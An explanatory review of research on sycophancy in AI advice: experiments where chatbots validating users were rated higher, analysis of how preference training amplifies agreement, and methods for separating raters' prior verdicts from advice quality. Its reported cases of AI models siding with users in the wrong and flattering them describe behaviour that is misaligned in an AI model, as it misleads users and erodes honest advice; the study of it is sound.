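People usually rate AI advice higher when it sides with them. In the blind comparisons of AI and human advice, nobody controlled which verdict each adviser reached, so agreement was only one possible explanation for a high score. Other researchers have instructed a chatbot to agree with some users and disagree with others, and users rated the agreeing chatbot roughly half a point to one point higher on a seven-point scale. Developers also train models on people's preferences, and this training can turn a small preference for agreement into a large one.

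### Conflicts in the user's own life

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran the best-known experiments of this kind. They started with 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. Eleven AI models, all from 2025 or earlier, sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

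In one experiment, 804 people read one of four such disputes and imagined themselves as the poster. They then read an AI answer that either sided with the poster or said the poster was in the wrong. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote both answers. The agreeing answer was its original response, and the critical one was a rewrite that used the arguments from a human reply.

In the other experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their lives, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

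The table shows how much higher or lower the average answers were with the agreeing AI than with the critical one.

| Question | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right was your behaviour? | +62% | +25% |
| Will you try to repair the relationship? | −28% | −10% |
| How good was the response? | +9% | +9% |
| Is the AI capable and dependable? | +6% | +8% |
| Is the AI moral and honest? | +6% | +9% |
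| Would you use it again for this? | +13% | +13% |

For their own conflicts, people rated the quality of agreeing answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. *Science* published an expanded version of the study in 2026, with more than 2,400 participants according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* that users in the expanded version also preferred the agreeing answers and trusted them more.

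After talking to the AI they rated higher, people were less willing to repair the relationship, which meant apologizing, doing something to make things better or changing their own behaviour. In the imagined conflicts, this is probably a bad result, since the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The result is harder to judge in the real conflicts, because nobody established who was at fault, and the critical AI may have pushed some people to apologize for things they had a right to do. Every participant also received advice, so the experiments can't show whether the agreeing AI lowered people's willingness or the critical one raised it.

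### Self-interest and the missing verdict

People discussing their own conflict usually have a verdict on it and a reason to want that verdict to be true, so they may rate an answer highly because it matches their verdict or because it favors them. People who think they were in the wrong would show which matters more. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user writes that they think they did something wrong, and the AI answers that they did what was right for them. The answer is welcome even though it contradicts the user's verdict, so if people like such answers, self-interest must be raising the score. But the researchers did not record participants' verdicts before the conversation, so they could not identify those who thought they were in the wrong.

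We don't know how many participants began by thinking they were in the right, and we can't infer it from the verdicts they gave after reading the advice, because the advice had already changed those verdicts. If 70% thought so, and matching a participant's view raised a rating by 1.2 points, as in the policy experiment, the agreeing AI would score 0.48 points higher for equally good answers. That is almost exactly the observed difference, but other combinations of these two numbers would fit just as well.

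The 9% gap was the same when participants only imagined being the poster and had no reputation of their own to protect. This suggests that self-interest isn't necessary to produce the gap, although the instructions asked participants to take the poster's side of the story.

Some of the critical AI's low scores may also have been deserved, because a model instructed to condemn whatever the user did will sometimes be unfair. There was also no neutral AI for comparison.

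In an exploratory analysis, the agreeing answers mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and were less likely to consider that person's perspective. This made their reasoning less complete, yet participants rated them as higher in quality. They also called the agreeing AI objective or fair about as often as other participants said this of the critical one.

People may lose less trust in an AI that criticizes them if it sounds like a friend rather than a machine. For the imagined conflicts, the researchers wrote each answer in a machine-like style and in the style of a close friend. In the machine-like style, agreement raised trust in the AI's morals by 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 7. Their estimates imply that the gain was close to zero in the friendly style, though with a wide margin of error.

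### Political chatbots that agree or disagree

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and wrote down their position on it before discussing it with a chatbot. The chatbot presented itself as a member of their own party or the other one. It either agreed or disagreed with them, independently of the party it claimed.

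Participants rated their satisfaction with the discussion on a five-point scale. They were most satisfied when a chatbot from their own party agreed with them. The table shows how much lower the other averages were.

| | Chatbot agrees | Chatbot disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own party | 0 | −0.80 |
| Other party | −0.28 | −0.71 |

Disagreement lowered satisfaction by 0.80 points when the chatbot came from the participant's own party and by 0.43 when it came from the other. The average drop is about 0.6 points, equivalent to 0.9 on a seven-point scale. Party made much less difference. Among chatbots that agreed with participants, those from their own party scored 0.28 points higher, while among those that disagreed, the other party's scored slightly higher. Because Kim and colleagues randomly assigned agreement and party separately, this is fairly strong evidence that agreement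 affects satisfaction independently of party. However, people may care less about a chatbot's party than a person's. About a quarter of participants misread the chatbot's stance, so the figures probably understate the effect of disagreement.

Satisfaction with a conversation is also different from its quality. The researchers scored participants' own messages for features such as civility, responsiveness and elaboration. Scores were highest with the disagreeing chatbot from the other party, even though participants enjoyed that conversation much less than one with an agreeing chatbot.

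In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked participants how biased chatbots were, which is closer to a judgment of quality. In three experiments, 3,285 people talked to chatbots, most of them about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. The researchers instructed some chatbots to validate the user's views and others to challenge them. Participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, although the instructions gave both a slant.

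The Bayesian defence of the agreement effect doesn't work for a validating chatbot, because it assumes that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to Ruth's. A chatbot that agrees with whatever she believes will repeat all of her mistakes, so its agreement shouldn't make her more confident. Ruth can hardly allow for this if she doesn't know that the chatbot was instructed to validate her. A researcher who does know should not treat the high score she gives the chatbot as evidence that it is fair.

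Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* that the last of the three experiments separated facts from validation. Some chatbots gave facts about the topic, while others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts were the main reason people's attitudes became more extreme, but validation was the main reason they enjoyed the conversation. An adviser could therefore please people by endorsing their verdict without giving them better reasons for it.

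People can also be influenced by a chatbot they don't trust much. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people prepared for an online discussion by talking to a chatbot that opposed their view, supported it or gave both sides. Constant opposition tended to lower people's trust in the chatbot, but the people who faced it were more likely than the others to change their opinions during the discussion.

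### How training enlarges a small preference

Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to build a reward model, a program that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

Sharma and colleagues (2023) examined people's choices between AI answers. They found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. This showed that the preference was present in the data, but not how training on that data would affect a model.

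Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a model agree more. They considered questions that reveal a user's false belief, which each possible answer either endorses or corrects. An idealized version of training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(*βr*), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here *r* is the answer's reward, and *β* measures how strongly training favours high rewards.

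Let *s* be the share of answers that agreed with the user before training. Let *m*₁ be the average of exp(*βr*) among agreeing answers and *m*₀ the average among corrections. Training changes the share of agreeing answers by

*s*(1 − *s*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / [*sm*₁ + (1 − *s*)*m*₀].

Agreement therefore grows exactly when *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. If training is weak, this means that agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections.

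Suppose people prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 55% of the time, and all answers of the same kind are equally popular. In the usual model of such comparisons, the difference in reward between two answers is the natural logarithm of the odds of preferring one to the other, which here is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. A model that originally agreed half the time would agree 55% of the time after training with *β* = 1, 73% with *β* = 5 and 88% with *β* = 10. Each unit of *β* multiplies the odds of agreement by 55/45, so agreement increases with *β* even though the raters' preference stays the same.

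The effect also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If it agreed 1% of the time, training with *β* = 10 would raise this to only 7%.

Raters can prefer most kinds of agreeing answer to a correction and still give agreement a lower average reward. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of agreeing answer. Nine beat the correction 55% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. The absurd answers bring the average reward for agreement below the reward for correction, so very weak training makes the model agree slightly less. Stronger training makes it agree more, because it nearly eliminates the absurd answers and leaves the nine kinds that raters prefer. Agreement rises from 50% to 52% when the training strength *β* is 1, and to 87% when *β* is 10.

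To see how often reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the best-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others.

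These reward models scored the truthful answer higher on most questions. Raters can mark down an agreeing answer for getting a fact wrong, but they seldom have as clear a reason to mark down an agreeable moral verdict. The experiment did not cover moral advice, where agreeing answers could well score higher more often.

Training can make a model more agreeable even when it doesn't reward agreement directly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models on answers rewritten in a warmer tone, without using any ratings. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Training on colder rewrites did not have this effect. So if raters reward a warm tone, training on their ratings might make a model more agreeable even if the raters don't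 care which verdict it gives.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses a user's false belief. For a given question, the penalty is

*λ* = max{0, ln(*m*₁/*m*₀)/*β*}.

In the example with a 55% preference, a *λ* of 0.2 exactly cancels the advantage of agreeing answers, so the model agrees as often as it did before training. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all models that agree no more often than the original, this one is closest to what ordinary training would have produced. It therefore keeps as much as possible of what the developer wanted from training.

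The penalty prevents agreement from increasing but doesn't remove agreement that was already there. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when an answer supports a belief only through its framing. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty mathematically and did not test it, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

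Moral advice poses a further problem because the penalty applies only when the user's belief is false. Nobody can give a developer a reliable list of false moral verdicts, such as those about unappealing dinners. Penalizing agreement with every moral verdict would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. The formula for how agreement grows still applies to moral advice, because it works for any feature of an answer, mistaken or not.

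### From users to outside raters

Most studies of moral advice use outside raters, who have no conflict of their own to defend and haven't told the adviser what they think. The half-point gap for people's own conflicts may therefore be a poor guide to outsiders' ratings. But outsiders still have opinions beforehand. In the policy experiment, people rated reasons that had nothing to do with their own conduct, and the gap was still about 1.2 points, so a large agreement effect doesn't require personal involvement.

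Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may favour answers that agree with the user either because the rater likes to see the user supported, even without sharing the user's belief, or because the rater shares the belief and prefers answers that match it. The researchers also conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, but have not tested this.

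An outside rater who wants to see the user supported will still reward sycophancy. A rater who prefers advice that matches their own verdict will reward it whoever is asking. If Ruth and Omar rate the answers to their own questions, training will push the model towards telling her to eat the meal and him to decline it. If a panel rates them instead, training will push the model towards giving both users the panel's majority verdict.

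In the invented example about *The Ethicist*, a panel split 70 to 30 chose the more popular of two equally good pieces of advice 64% of the time. If a panel prefers the advice to eat that often, and the model initially gave each piece of advice half the time, training with *β* = 5 would make it recommend eating 95% of the time. Omar would be unlikely to call this model sycophantic, because it would nearly always disagree with him.

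## How can a rater's prior verdict be measured and taken out of the score?

A researcher can remove much of the agreement effect by asking raters for their own verdicts before they see any advice, then comparing the advice within each group of raters who share a verdict. This adds only a question or two to the survey. The adjusted score still depends on assumptions about why the groups disagree, which are harder to check.

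### The design step by step

Raters first read the case without the advice and say what the person should do and how sure they are of that answer. For the unappealing dinner, one slider from "certainly decline" to "certainly eat" could record both answers. The case should include any facts that raters might otherwise imagine differently, such as how easily the friend is hurt. Mixing the case with several unrelated ones makes it harder for raters to guess which of their answers matters.

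The researcher then randomly gives each rater advice either to eat the meal or to decline it, so both texts have readers from both sides under the same conditions. To compare an AI with a human adviser, the researcher would ideally have each write advice for both verdicts. The researcher can then compare the AI's advice to eat with the human's advice to eat, and neither adviser gains by picking the popular side. People may write less well for a verdict they reject, though. If the human advice already exists, as with a newspaper column, the researcher can at least ask the AI to argue for the columnist's verdict.

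For each camp, the researcher subtracts the average score for declining from the average score for eating. As in the policy experiment, this gap is *Q* + *d* for one camp and *Q* − *d* for the other, provided that both camps see the same difference in quality and favour their own side equally. So *Q* is the average of the two gaps, and *d* is half the difference between them. No expert has to judge which text is better, because each camp reads both.

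### A panel split 70 to 30

Suppose 70% of a panel holds some verdict V, a match is worth one point, and the advice against V is better reasoned by 0.3 points. If the advice for V would get a 4 from someone who rejects V, the scores are as follows:

| | Advice for V | Advice against V |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who hold V (70%) | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Raters who reject V (30%) | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Average over all raters | 4.7 | 4.6 |
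| Average with both camps weighted equally | 4.5 | 4.8 |

The plain average puts the worse text ahead by 0.1. Weighting the camps equally restores the better text's 0.3 lead, because half the weight in each text's score then goes to people who agree with it.

The correction makes the result somewhat less precise because it gives more weight to the smaller camp's scores. Suppose 200 raters each score one text, and scores within a camp have a standard deviation of 1.5. The margin of error on the adjusted lead is then about 0.45 points, too wide to tell a lead of 0.3 from no lead. Cutting the margin to 0.2 would take about 1,000 raters. If the 200 raters split 95% to 5%, only five people who reject V would read each text, and the margin would be nearly one point.

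The same arithmetic works on real data. In *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, 662 people, grouped by whether they already believed in the effects of violent video games, rated one study that found an effect and another that found none. Believers rated the first study 1.50 points higher than the second (4.71 against 3.21), while sceptics rated it 0.79 points lower (3.36 against 4.15). So *d* is about 1.15, and the study that found an effect leads by about 0.36. A plain average across participants would have put the lead at 0.58, because 60% of them were believers.

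### If one camp favours its own side more

The 0.36 is a difference in quality only if believers and sceptics favour their own side equally. If believers add 1.50 points for a match and sceptics add only 0.79, the observed scores could come from two equally good studies. The invented panel's scores would also fit two equally good texts if a match were worth 0.7 points to people who hold V and 1.3 to people who reject it. Jirschitzka and colleagues found such differences with arguments for and against online courses.

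One reason to record confidence is that it identifies undecided raters. Neither text matches their view, so the gap in their scores should be close to *Q*. If the advice against V is better, they will prefer it by about 0.3 points, and if the texts are equally good, they will have no preference. Dividing people into believers and sceptics is the standard procedure in this literature, according to *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, but it discards the information that undecided raters provide. A researcher can instead plot the gap against how strongly people lean each way, with a separate line for each side, and read the gap at the point where people lean neither way.

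However, few raters may be undecided, and those who are may know or care less about the case than the others. Using many cases also helps, provided the AI's verdict is popular in some and unpopular in others, because an imbalance between the camps is then less likely to favour the same adviser every time.

### The Argument Evaluation Test

Keith Stanovich and Richard West (1997) measured the influence of prior opinion separately for each person. Their Argument Evaluation Test has 23 items about a fictional man called Dale. People first rate how much they agree with Dale's beliefs. They then read short exchanges in which Dale states a belief and a reason for it, a critic objects, and Dale replies. They rate the strength of Dale's reply from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong). *Measuring university students’ ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies* describes the topics as general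 ones, such as political and social issues.

The test also needs a standard of quality. Stanovich and West used the median rating of eight experts, according to a passage from their paper in *How to test rationality?*, a thread on an online philosophy forum. They could then run a regression, a calculation that finds the weights which best predict one person's ratings across the items. In simplified form it is

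rating = *a* + *b*₁ × (experts' rating) + *b*₂ × (own agreement with Dale).

The weight *b*₁ is how much the person's rating rises for each extra point in the experts' rating, with the person's opinion held fixed. The weight *b*₂ is how much the person's rating rises for each extra point of agreement, with the experts' rating held fixed.

Suppose Ruth's ratings fit *a* = 0.7, *b*₁ = 0.5 and *b*₂ = 0.25. For a reply that the experts rate 3, she would give about 3.2 if she strongly agrees with Dale (4) and about 2.45 if she strongly disagrees (1). Her opinion can therefore move her rating by 0.75 points, half as much as the reply's quality can.

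Researchers usually express such weights in standard deviations so they can compare predictors that vary by different amounts. If the standard deviation is 1 for both Ruth's ratings and her opinions, and 0.8 for the experts' ratings, her standardized weights are 0.40 for quality and 0.25 for opinion.

Both weights have to be read together, because a low weight for opinion can come from a fair rater or from someone who ticks boxes at random. A fair and careful rater will also have a high weight for quality. One person's weights are rough estimates, because they come from only 23 ratings. Ruth's weight of 0.25 would have a standard error of about 0.2, so she might have no agreement effect. An average over a few hundred raters would be much more reliable.

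The regression treats the experts' ratings as the truth, so if the experts' own opinions affect their ratings, people who share those opinions will look like better judges of quality. Contributors to the forum thread couldn't agree about an item on an expensive government project, and one of them thought there was too little information to judge Dale's reply. A study of moral advice can avoid relying on experts if people on both sides score every text, because the researcher can then estimate each text's quality from those scores.

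### Why the verdict has to come first

If researchers ask raters whether they agree with the advice only after showing it to them, the advice may already have changed the raters' minds. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, measured how much this happens in three experiments with people in the United Kingdom.

In the first study, 189 people read six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns that it would sell for $300 online. Participants read advice for either the selfish or the altruistic option, and only then rated what the person should do on a slider from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic). GPT-4o wrote all of the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a philosopher. Selfish advice led to answers about 13 points more selfish, whoever had supposedly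 written it.

Participants rated the altruistic advice 79 out of 100 for quality and the selfish advice 39. Some of this gap may be an agreement effect, since people in the third experiment who were asked about such dilemmas before reading any advice leaned well towards the altruistic side, at about 25 on the slider. The selfish advice may also have been worse, since it assured the seller that the uncle would probably see a broken promise as a smart financial move. Without the participants' prior verdicts, nobody can tell how much each explanation contributes.

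The second experiment did record verdicts beforehand. Its 490 participants first answered either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, along with five filler dilemmas. They then questioned a chatbot called AdviceAI, which gave half of them sensible answers and the other half useless ones, such as advice to deal with lazy teammates through interpretive dance and potted plants. Finally, everyone read a piece of advice taken from the first experiment but attributed to AdviceAI, and answered the dilemma again.

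Answers moved by 18.5 points on average. Some of this was probably ordinary wavering, which can't be separated out because there was no group without advice, but the changes mostly followed the advice. Among people who had seen the sensible chatbot, selfish advice moved answers about 18 points towards the selfish side, and altruistic advice moved them about 6 points the other way. People who had seen the useless chatbot trusted it much less, but its advice changed their answers about as much.

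In the third experiment, 663 people used the sensible chatbot and then read a selfish recommendation. One group got the original reasons. Another got no reasons, only the recommendation and a neutral restatement of the dilemma to make up the length. The last group got absurd reasons, for example that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

Advice with good reasons did not persuade people significantly more than advice with no reasons. Answers in those two groups combined fell from 25.3 to 16.9, and advice without reasons shifted answers by about 7 points on its own. Advice with absurd reasons moved answers 7 points in the opposite direction, but Landes and colleagues had not predicted this and treat it with caution. They conclude that people defer to advice as long as it seems good enough. Participants may also have supplied the missing reason themselves,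 since anyone told to take the higher offer can see that it brings in another $100. In the earlier experiment with ChatGPT's advice on sacrificing one life to save five, people also changed their judgments without being given an argument.

Asking for raters' verdicts after they read the advice can make the agreement effect look too large. Suppose agreement has no effect on ratings. Fifty raters hold verdict V and fifty reject it, and in each group 20 people rate the advice for V a 6 and 30 rate it a 4, for an average of 4.8. If the 20 opponents who gave it a 6 come to accept V after reading, a researcher who then asks for verdicts will find 70 people who agree with the advice and rate it 5.1 on average, and 30 who disagree and rate it 4.0. This looks like an agreement effect of 1.1 points.

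The error can also make the effect look too small. Suppose that a match really is worth one point, so supporters of V give the advice a 5 and opponents give it a 4. If 20 opponents adopt V simply because the adviser recommended it, but think no better of the advice, the apparent effect shrinks to 0.7. The third experiment suggests this could happen in practice. People rated the chatbot higher when it gave good reasons than when it gave none, but their verdicts moved about as much either way, so a changed verdict is a poor guide to what someone thinks of the advice.

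Landes and colleagues collected both prior verdicts and ratings in the second experiment, but they compared the ratings by the direction of the advice, not by whether the advice matched each participant's own view. Their data are public, so someone could still make the second comparison.

### Does asking first commit the rater?

Once Ruth has told a researcher that the guest should eat the meal, she may feel bound to defend her answer. Andrejević, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2020), in *Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated*, list several ways a first answer could make people less likely to change their minds. They may keep it because it is already their answer, or use it as a starting point and adjust too little. They may also like an option more after choosing it, or pay less attention to information that doesn't fit their first impression. These last two effects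 could change Ruth's rating of the advice even if she never reconsiders her verdict.

Andrejević and colleagues tested whether people stick to their first moral judgment. Their 313 participants saw a virtual player share part of $10 with another player and judged how morally good or bad this was. They then learned how generous the recipient had been to someone else in an earlier round, and judged the same act again. Most changed their judgments to take this into account. A substantial minority held back from condemning low offers until they knew the context, and another minority was lenient towards low offers both times. A first answer evidently doesn't stop people from changing their opinions when they learn a new fact, but moral advice often contains only new arguments about facts the reader already knows.

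In the second experiment by Landes and colleagues, participants who had stated a view also changed it substantially after receiving only advice. Deans-Browne and Singmann found that people's beliefs had the same effect on their ratings of arguments whether they stated those beliefs before or after rating. So asking for a rater's verdict first probably does little harm, although the arguments in that study were about politics, and people may feel more bound by an answer about their own morals.

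To check whether asking for a verdict beforehand changes the ratings, a researcher can ask only a random half of the panel for one. The check isn't very sensitive. If asking first raised the agreement effect from 1 to 1.5 points, the gap between the texts' scores would change by only 0.2 points on a panel split 70 to 30, and not at all on an evenly split one.

### Verdicts that change within a week

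Asking raters for their verdict some weeks before the ratings, as Edwards and Smith did, makes them less likely to feel committed to it, but they may change their minds in the meantime. For *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had 288 people judge six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and then judge them again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed so that people would be less likely to recognize the cases.

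Between the two sessions, 49% of the answers changed on the seven-point scale, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should do it" to "should not" or the reverse. The share that crossed ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma, and more than half of the participants crossed at least once. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, over half the scale, so few came from people whose answers were near the middle. Some of the changes may have been careless answers rather than real changes of mind. The correlation between sessions was 0.66, similar to what other researchers have found for other measures of moral judgment, so answers to life-and-death dilemmas don't seem unusually unstable.

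Changes on this scale would undo part of the correction. Suppose the panel is again split 70 to 30, and 14 of every 100 raters switch sides between giving their verdict and reading the advice, seven in each direction. The researcher's list of 70 people who hold V now includes seven who reject it, and the list of 30 who reject V includes seven who hold it. Weighting the two lists equally gives the better text a lead of 0.17 points instead of 0.3, and the agreement effect appears to be 0.67 instead of 1. The errors don't cancel because seven is a much larger share of 30 than of 70.

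Recording the verdict in the same session as the advice ratings, with filler cases in between, seems better because the evidence that raters change their verdicts over a week is stronger than the evidence that asking first distorts the ratings. A researcher who has to use separate sessions could ask for the verdict twice and keep only the raters who answer consistently, but these raters may also have the firmest opinions and show the largest agreement effects.

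### When the correction removes too much

The correction treats any difference between the camps as an effect of their verdicts, but one camp may know more. Suppose the case is about a nurse who wonders whether to report a colleague for drinking. Seventy raters have worked in hospitals and know that a report usually leads to treatment, so they favour reporting. They rate the advice to report one point higher because the advice against it wrongly assumes that the colleague will be fired. The other thirty don't notice the mistake and rate the advice against reporting one point higher.

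Weighting both camps equally makes the two texts tie, even though one of them rests on a factual error. The plain average would have put the advice to report ahead by 0.4 points. Adjusting statistically for prior verdict has the same flaw. A rater's verdict and rating both come from the same knowledge, so removing the verdict's influence on the rating also removes some of the knowledge's influence.

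The obvious remedy is to state the relevant facts in the case, so that everyone knows what a report leads to before giving a verdict. The researcher can also test what raters know and compare people with equal knowledge. In the policy experiment, adjusting for knowledge reduced the agreement effect only slightly, which suggests that knowledge isn't usually the main cause. Superior moral judgment would be much harder to adjust for. If one camp has it, its members are right to prefer advice that matches their view, as in the Bayesian defence, but the researcher has no test to identify them.

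### Whose views count

Giving the two camps equal weight makes each rater in the smaller camp count for more. In the panel split 70 to 30, each person in the minority counts about 2.3 times as much as each person in the majority. If 95 raters think it is wrong to shoot a neighbour's dog and five think it is fine, each of the five counts 19 times as much as each of the 95. A researcher may well hesitate to give those five half the weight in judging which advice about the dog is better.

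If both camps see the same difference in quality and favour their own side equally, the weights only cancel the agreement effect, and choosing them requires no judgment about whose moral views deserve respect. But people may disagree about how strong an argument is for reasons other than the agreement effect. If they do, the researcher has no single *Q* to recover, and the adjusted score partly reflects a decision about how much each camp's judgment should count.

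The result also depends on how the researcher groups the verdicts. Some raters may think the guest should finish the meal, others that a few polite bites are enough, and others that the guest should decline. If the researcher gives these three groups equal weight, the raters who want the guest to eat something get two thirds of the total weight. If the researcher merges the first two groups into one, those raters get half.

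Publishing each camp's scores next to any adjusted average lets readers choose their own weights and see how each text did with people who rejected its verdict. In the panel split 70 to 30, the advice against V gets 4.3 from people who disagree with it, while the advice for V gets 4.0 from its opponents.

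## Can people judge moral reasoning apart from its conclusion?

People can judge moral reasoning apart from its conclusion to some extent. They usually rate better reasons higher, whichever side the reasons support, but they also give extra credit to their own side. If researchers ask raters for their own verdicts beforehand, they can correct for this extra credit afterward. The correction and its assumptions would matter less if raters could avoid giving the extra credit in the first place.

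### The Moral Competence Test

Georg Lind, a German psychologist, developed the Moral Competence Test in the 1970s to measure people's ability to judge moral reasoning apart from its conclusion. People read two short stories. In one, workers break into their company's offices to find proof that managers are eavesdropping on them. In the other, a doctor gives a dying woman the fatal overdose she has asked for. After each story, people say how much they agree with the decision. They then rate six arguments for it and six against it, from −4 (reject) to +4 (accept).

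Each set of six has one argument for each stage of moral reasoning in the theory of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. Kohlberg thought that people pass through the stages in order as they mature, and that reasoning at later stages is more adequate. These invented examples apply the stages to the unappealing dinner:

| Stage | Kind of reason | A reason to eat the meal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | Your friend will be furious if you don't. |
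| 2 | Self-interest and exchange | They'll do you a favour in return. |
| 3 | Being good in the eyes of others | A nice guest would eat it. |
| 4 | Rules and social order | Guests are supposed to eat what the host serves. |
| 5 | Agreements and rights | You accepted the invitation, and your friend relied on that. |
| 6 | Universal principles | Anyone's kindness deserves respect, whatever it tastes like. |

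Lind (2017), in *From Donders’ Dilemma to Objective Internal Assessment*, treats moral competence as the ability to rate other people's arguments by their moral quality instead of by whether they support one's own opinion. A single rating can't reveal this ability. In Lind's example, two people both give +4 to a Stage 6 argument for their own side, but their other ratings show that one likes every argument for that side, while the other likes Stage 6 arguments on either side.

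### Scoring one dilemma

The result of the test is the C-score, which runs from 0 to 100. Lind (2021), in *Making Human Traits Visible, Objectively and Validly, through Experimentally Designed Questionnaires*, defines it as the share of the variation in a person's ratings that comes from the moral quality of the arguments. As a formula,

*C* = 100 × *S*(stage) / *S*(total).

*S*(total) is the sum of the squared differences between each rating and the person's average rating. *S*(stage) is the same sum after replacing each rating with the person's average for that stage.

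Suppose Ruth, who thinks the guest should eat the meal, rates twelve arguments about the dinner:

| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons to eat | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Reasons to decline | −4 | −3 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Her overall average is zero, so *S*(total) is the sum of her squared ratings, which is 68. The squared stage averages add up to 10, and each average covers two ratings, so *S*(stage) is twice that, or 20. Her C-score is 20/68, or about 29%. The other 71% comes from which side each argument supports, because she adds two points to her ratings of arguments for her own side and subtracts two from those for the other.

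The full test works the same way, with 24 ratings, four for each stage. Its total also includes any difference in how the person rates arguments about the two stories.

### What a low score means

Lind reports that average C-scores are rarely above 30 and concludes that most people judge arguments mostly or even solely by whether they agree with them. Lind also treats a score of 20 as a threshold above which people's moral principles begin to influence what they do in experiments.

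Low scores are weaker evidence of bias than this suggests, because people who answer at random get them too. On the full test, each of the six stage averages is based on four ratings. If those ratings are random, the stage averages will still differ a little by chance, which on average accounts for 5/23 of the variation and gives a C-score of 22. With only one story and twelve ratings, random answers would average 5/11, or 45, which is higher than Ruth's score. An average between 20 and 30 on the full test could therefore come from strong bias, careless answers or a mixture. The share of variation due to side would help distinguish these, because it is only about 4% for random answers on the full test.

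The C-score is also a share, so it doesn't show how many points separate a person's ratings of the best and worst reasons. Suppose Omar gives 1 to every argument from Stages 4 to 6 and 0 to all the others, on both sides. His score is 100, although he rates the best reasons only one point above the worst. Ruth rates them four points apart on each side, but she also favours her own side by four points, and her score is 29. If she favoured her own side by 1.8 points, as people did on a scale of the same length in the policy experiment, her score would rise to 67.

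A person who consistently preferred Stage 1 arguments to Stage 6 arguments could also score 100 on the test. Lind accepts this because the test measures whether people apply their own moral principles consistently, not whether they have the right ones. A researcher looking for good judges of advice also needs to know which reasons the judges prefer.

People tend to prefer arguments from Kohlberg's later stages. Lind reports that ratings have followed the order of the stages in nearly all studies. Six stages can be ordered in 720 ways, so this is very unlikely to be chance. Each stage has as many arguments on one side as on the other, so a preference for one's own side largely cancels out of the stage averages. Even people with a strong agreement effect can therefore help show which kinds of reasons a panel finds better. Some of the preference may be for lofty wording, though, since an appeal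 to universal principles sounds nobler than an appeal to self-interest.

### Arguments about the Iraq war

LaLlave adapted the test to a real controversy in *Moral Judgment Competence and Attitude as Moderators of Decisions Concerning War* (2006). In 2004, a year after the invasion of Iraq, 397 people rated six arguments for the war from speeches by George W. Bush and Tony Blair, and six against it from speeches by Jacques Chirac and Gerhard Schröder. Most were German school students, and 88% of all respondents opposed the war. The speeches supplied arguments only from Stages 3 to 6.

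LaLlave measured how much each feature of an argument improved predictions of whether people would accept it. Knowing which side the argument took reduced the prediction error by 23%, or by 37% in a model that let the effect of side vary from person to person. Knowing the argument's stage reduced the error by only 6%.

It would be easy to put the whole effect of side down to agreement. But on such a lopsided panel, people may have preferred the anti-war arguments because they agreed with them or because those arguments were better. LaLlave's fitted lines help to separate the two. Averaged over the four stages, they give the following gaps on a seven-point scale:

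| View of the war | Extra acceptance of anti-war arguments |
|---|---|
| Strongly opposed | 2.2 |
| Undecided | 1.1 |
| Strongly in favour | 0.1 |

Undecided people preferred the anti-war arguments about half as strongly as strong opponents of the war did. If agreement were the only cause, undecided people would have no preference and supporters would prefer the pro-war arguments. The anti-war arguments may have been better, or may have looked better after a year of war. Everyone also read the pro-war arguments first, which could have affected the ratings. The estimate for supporters is rough because only about 32 people were in favour of the war.

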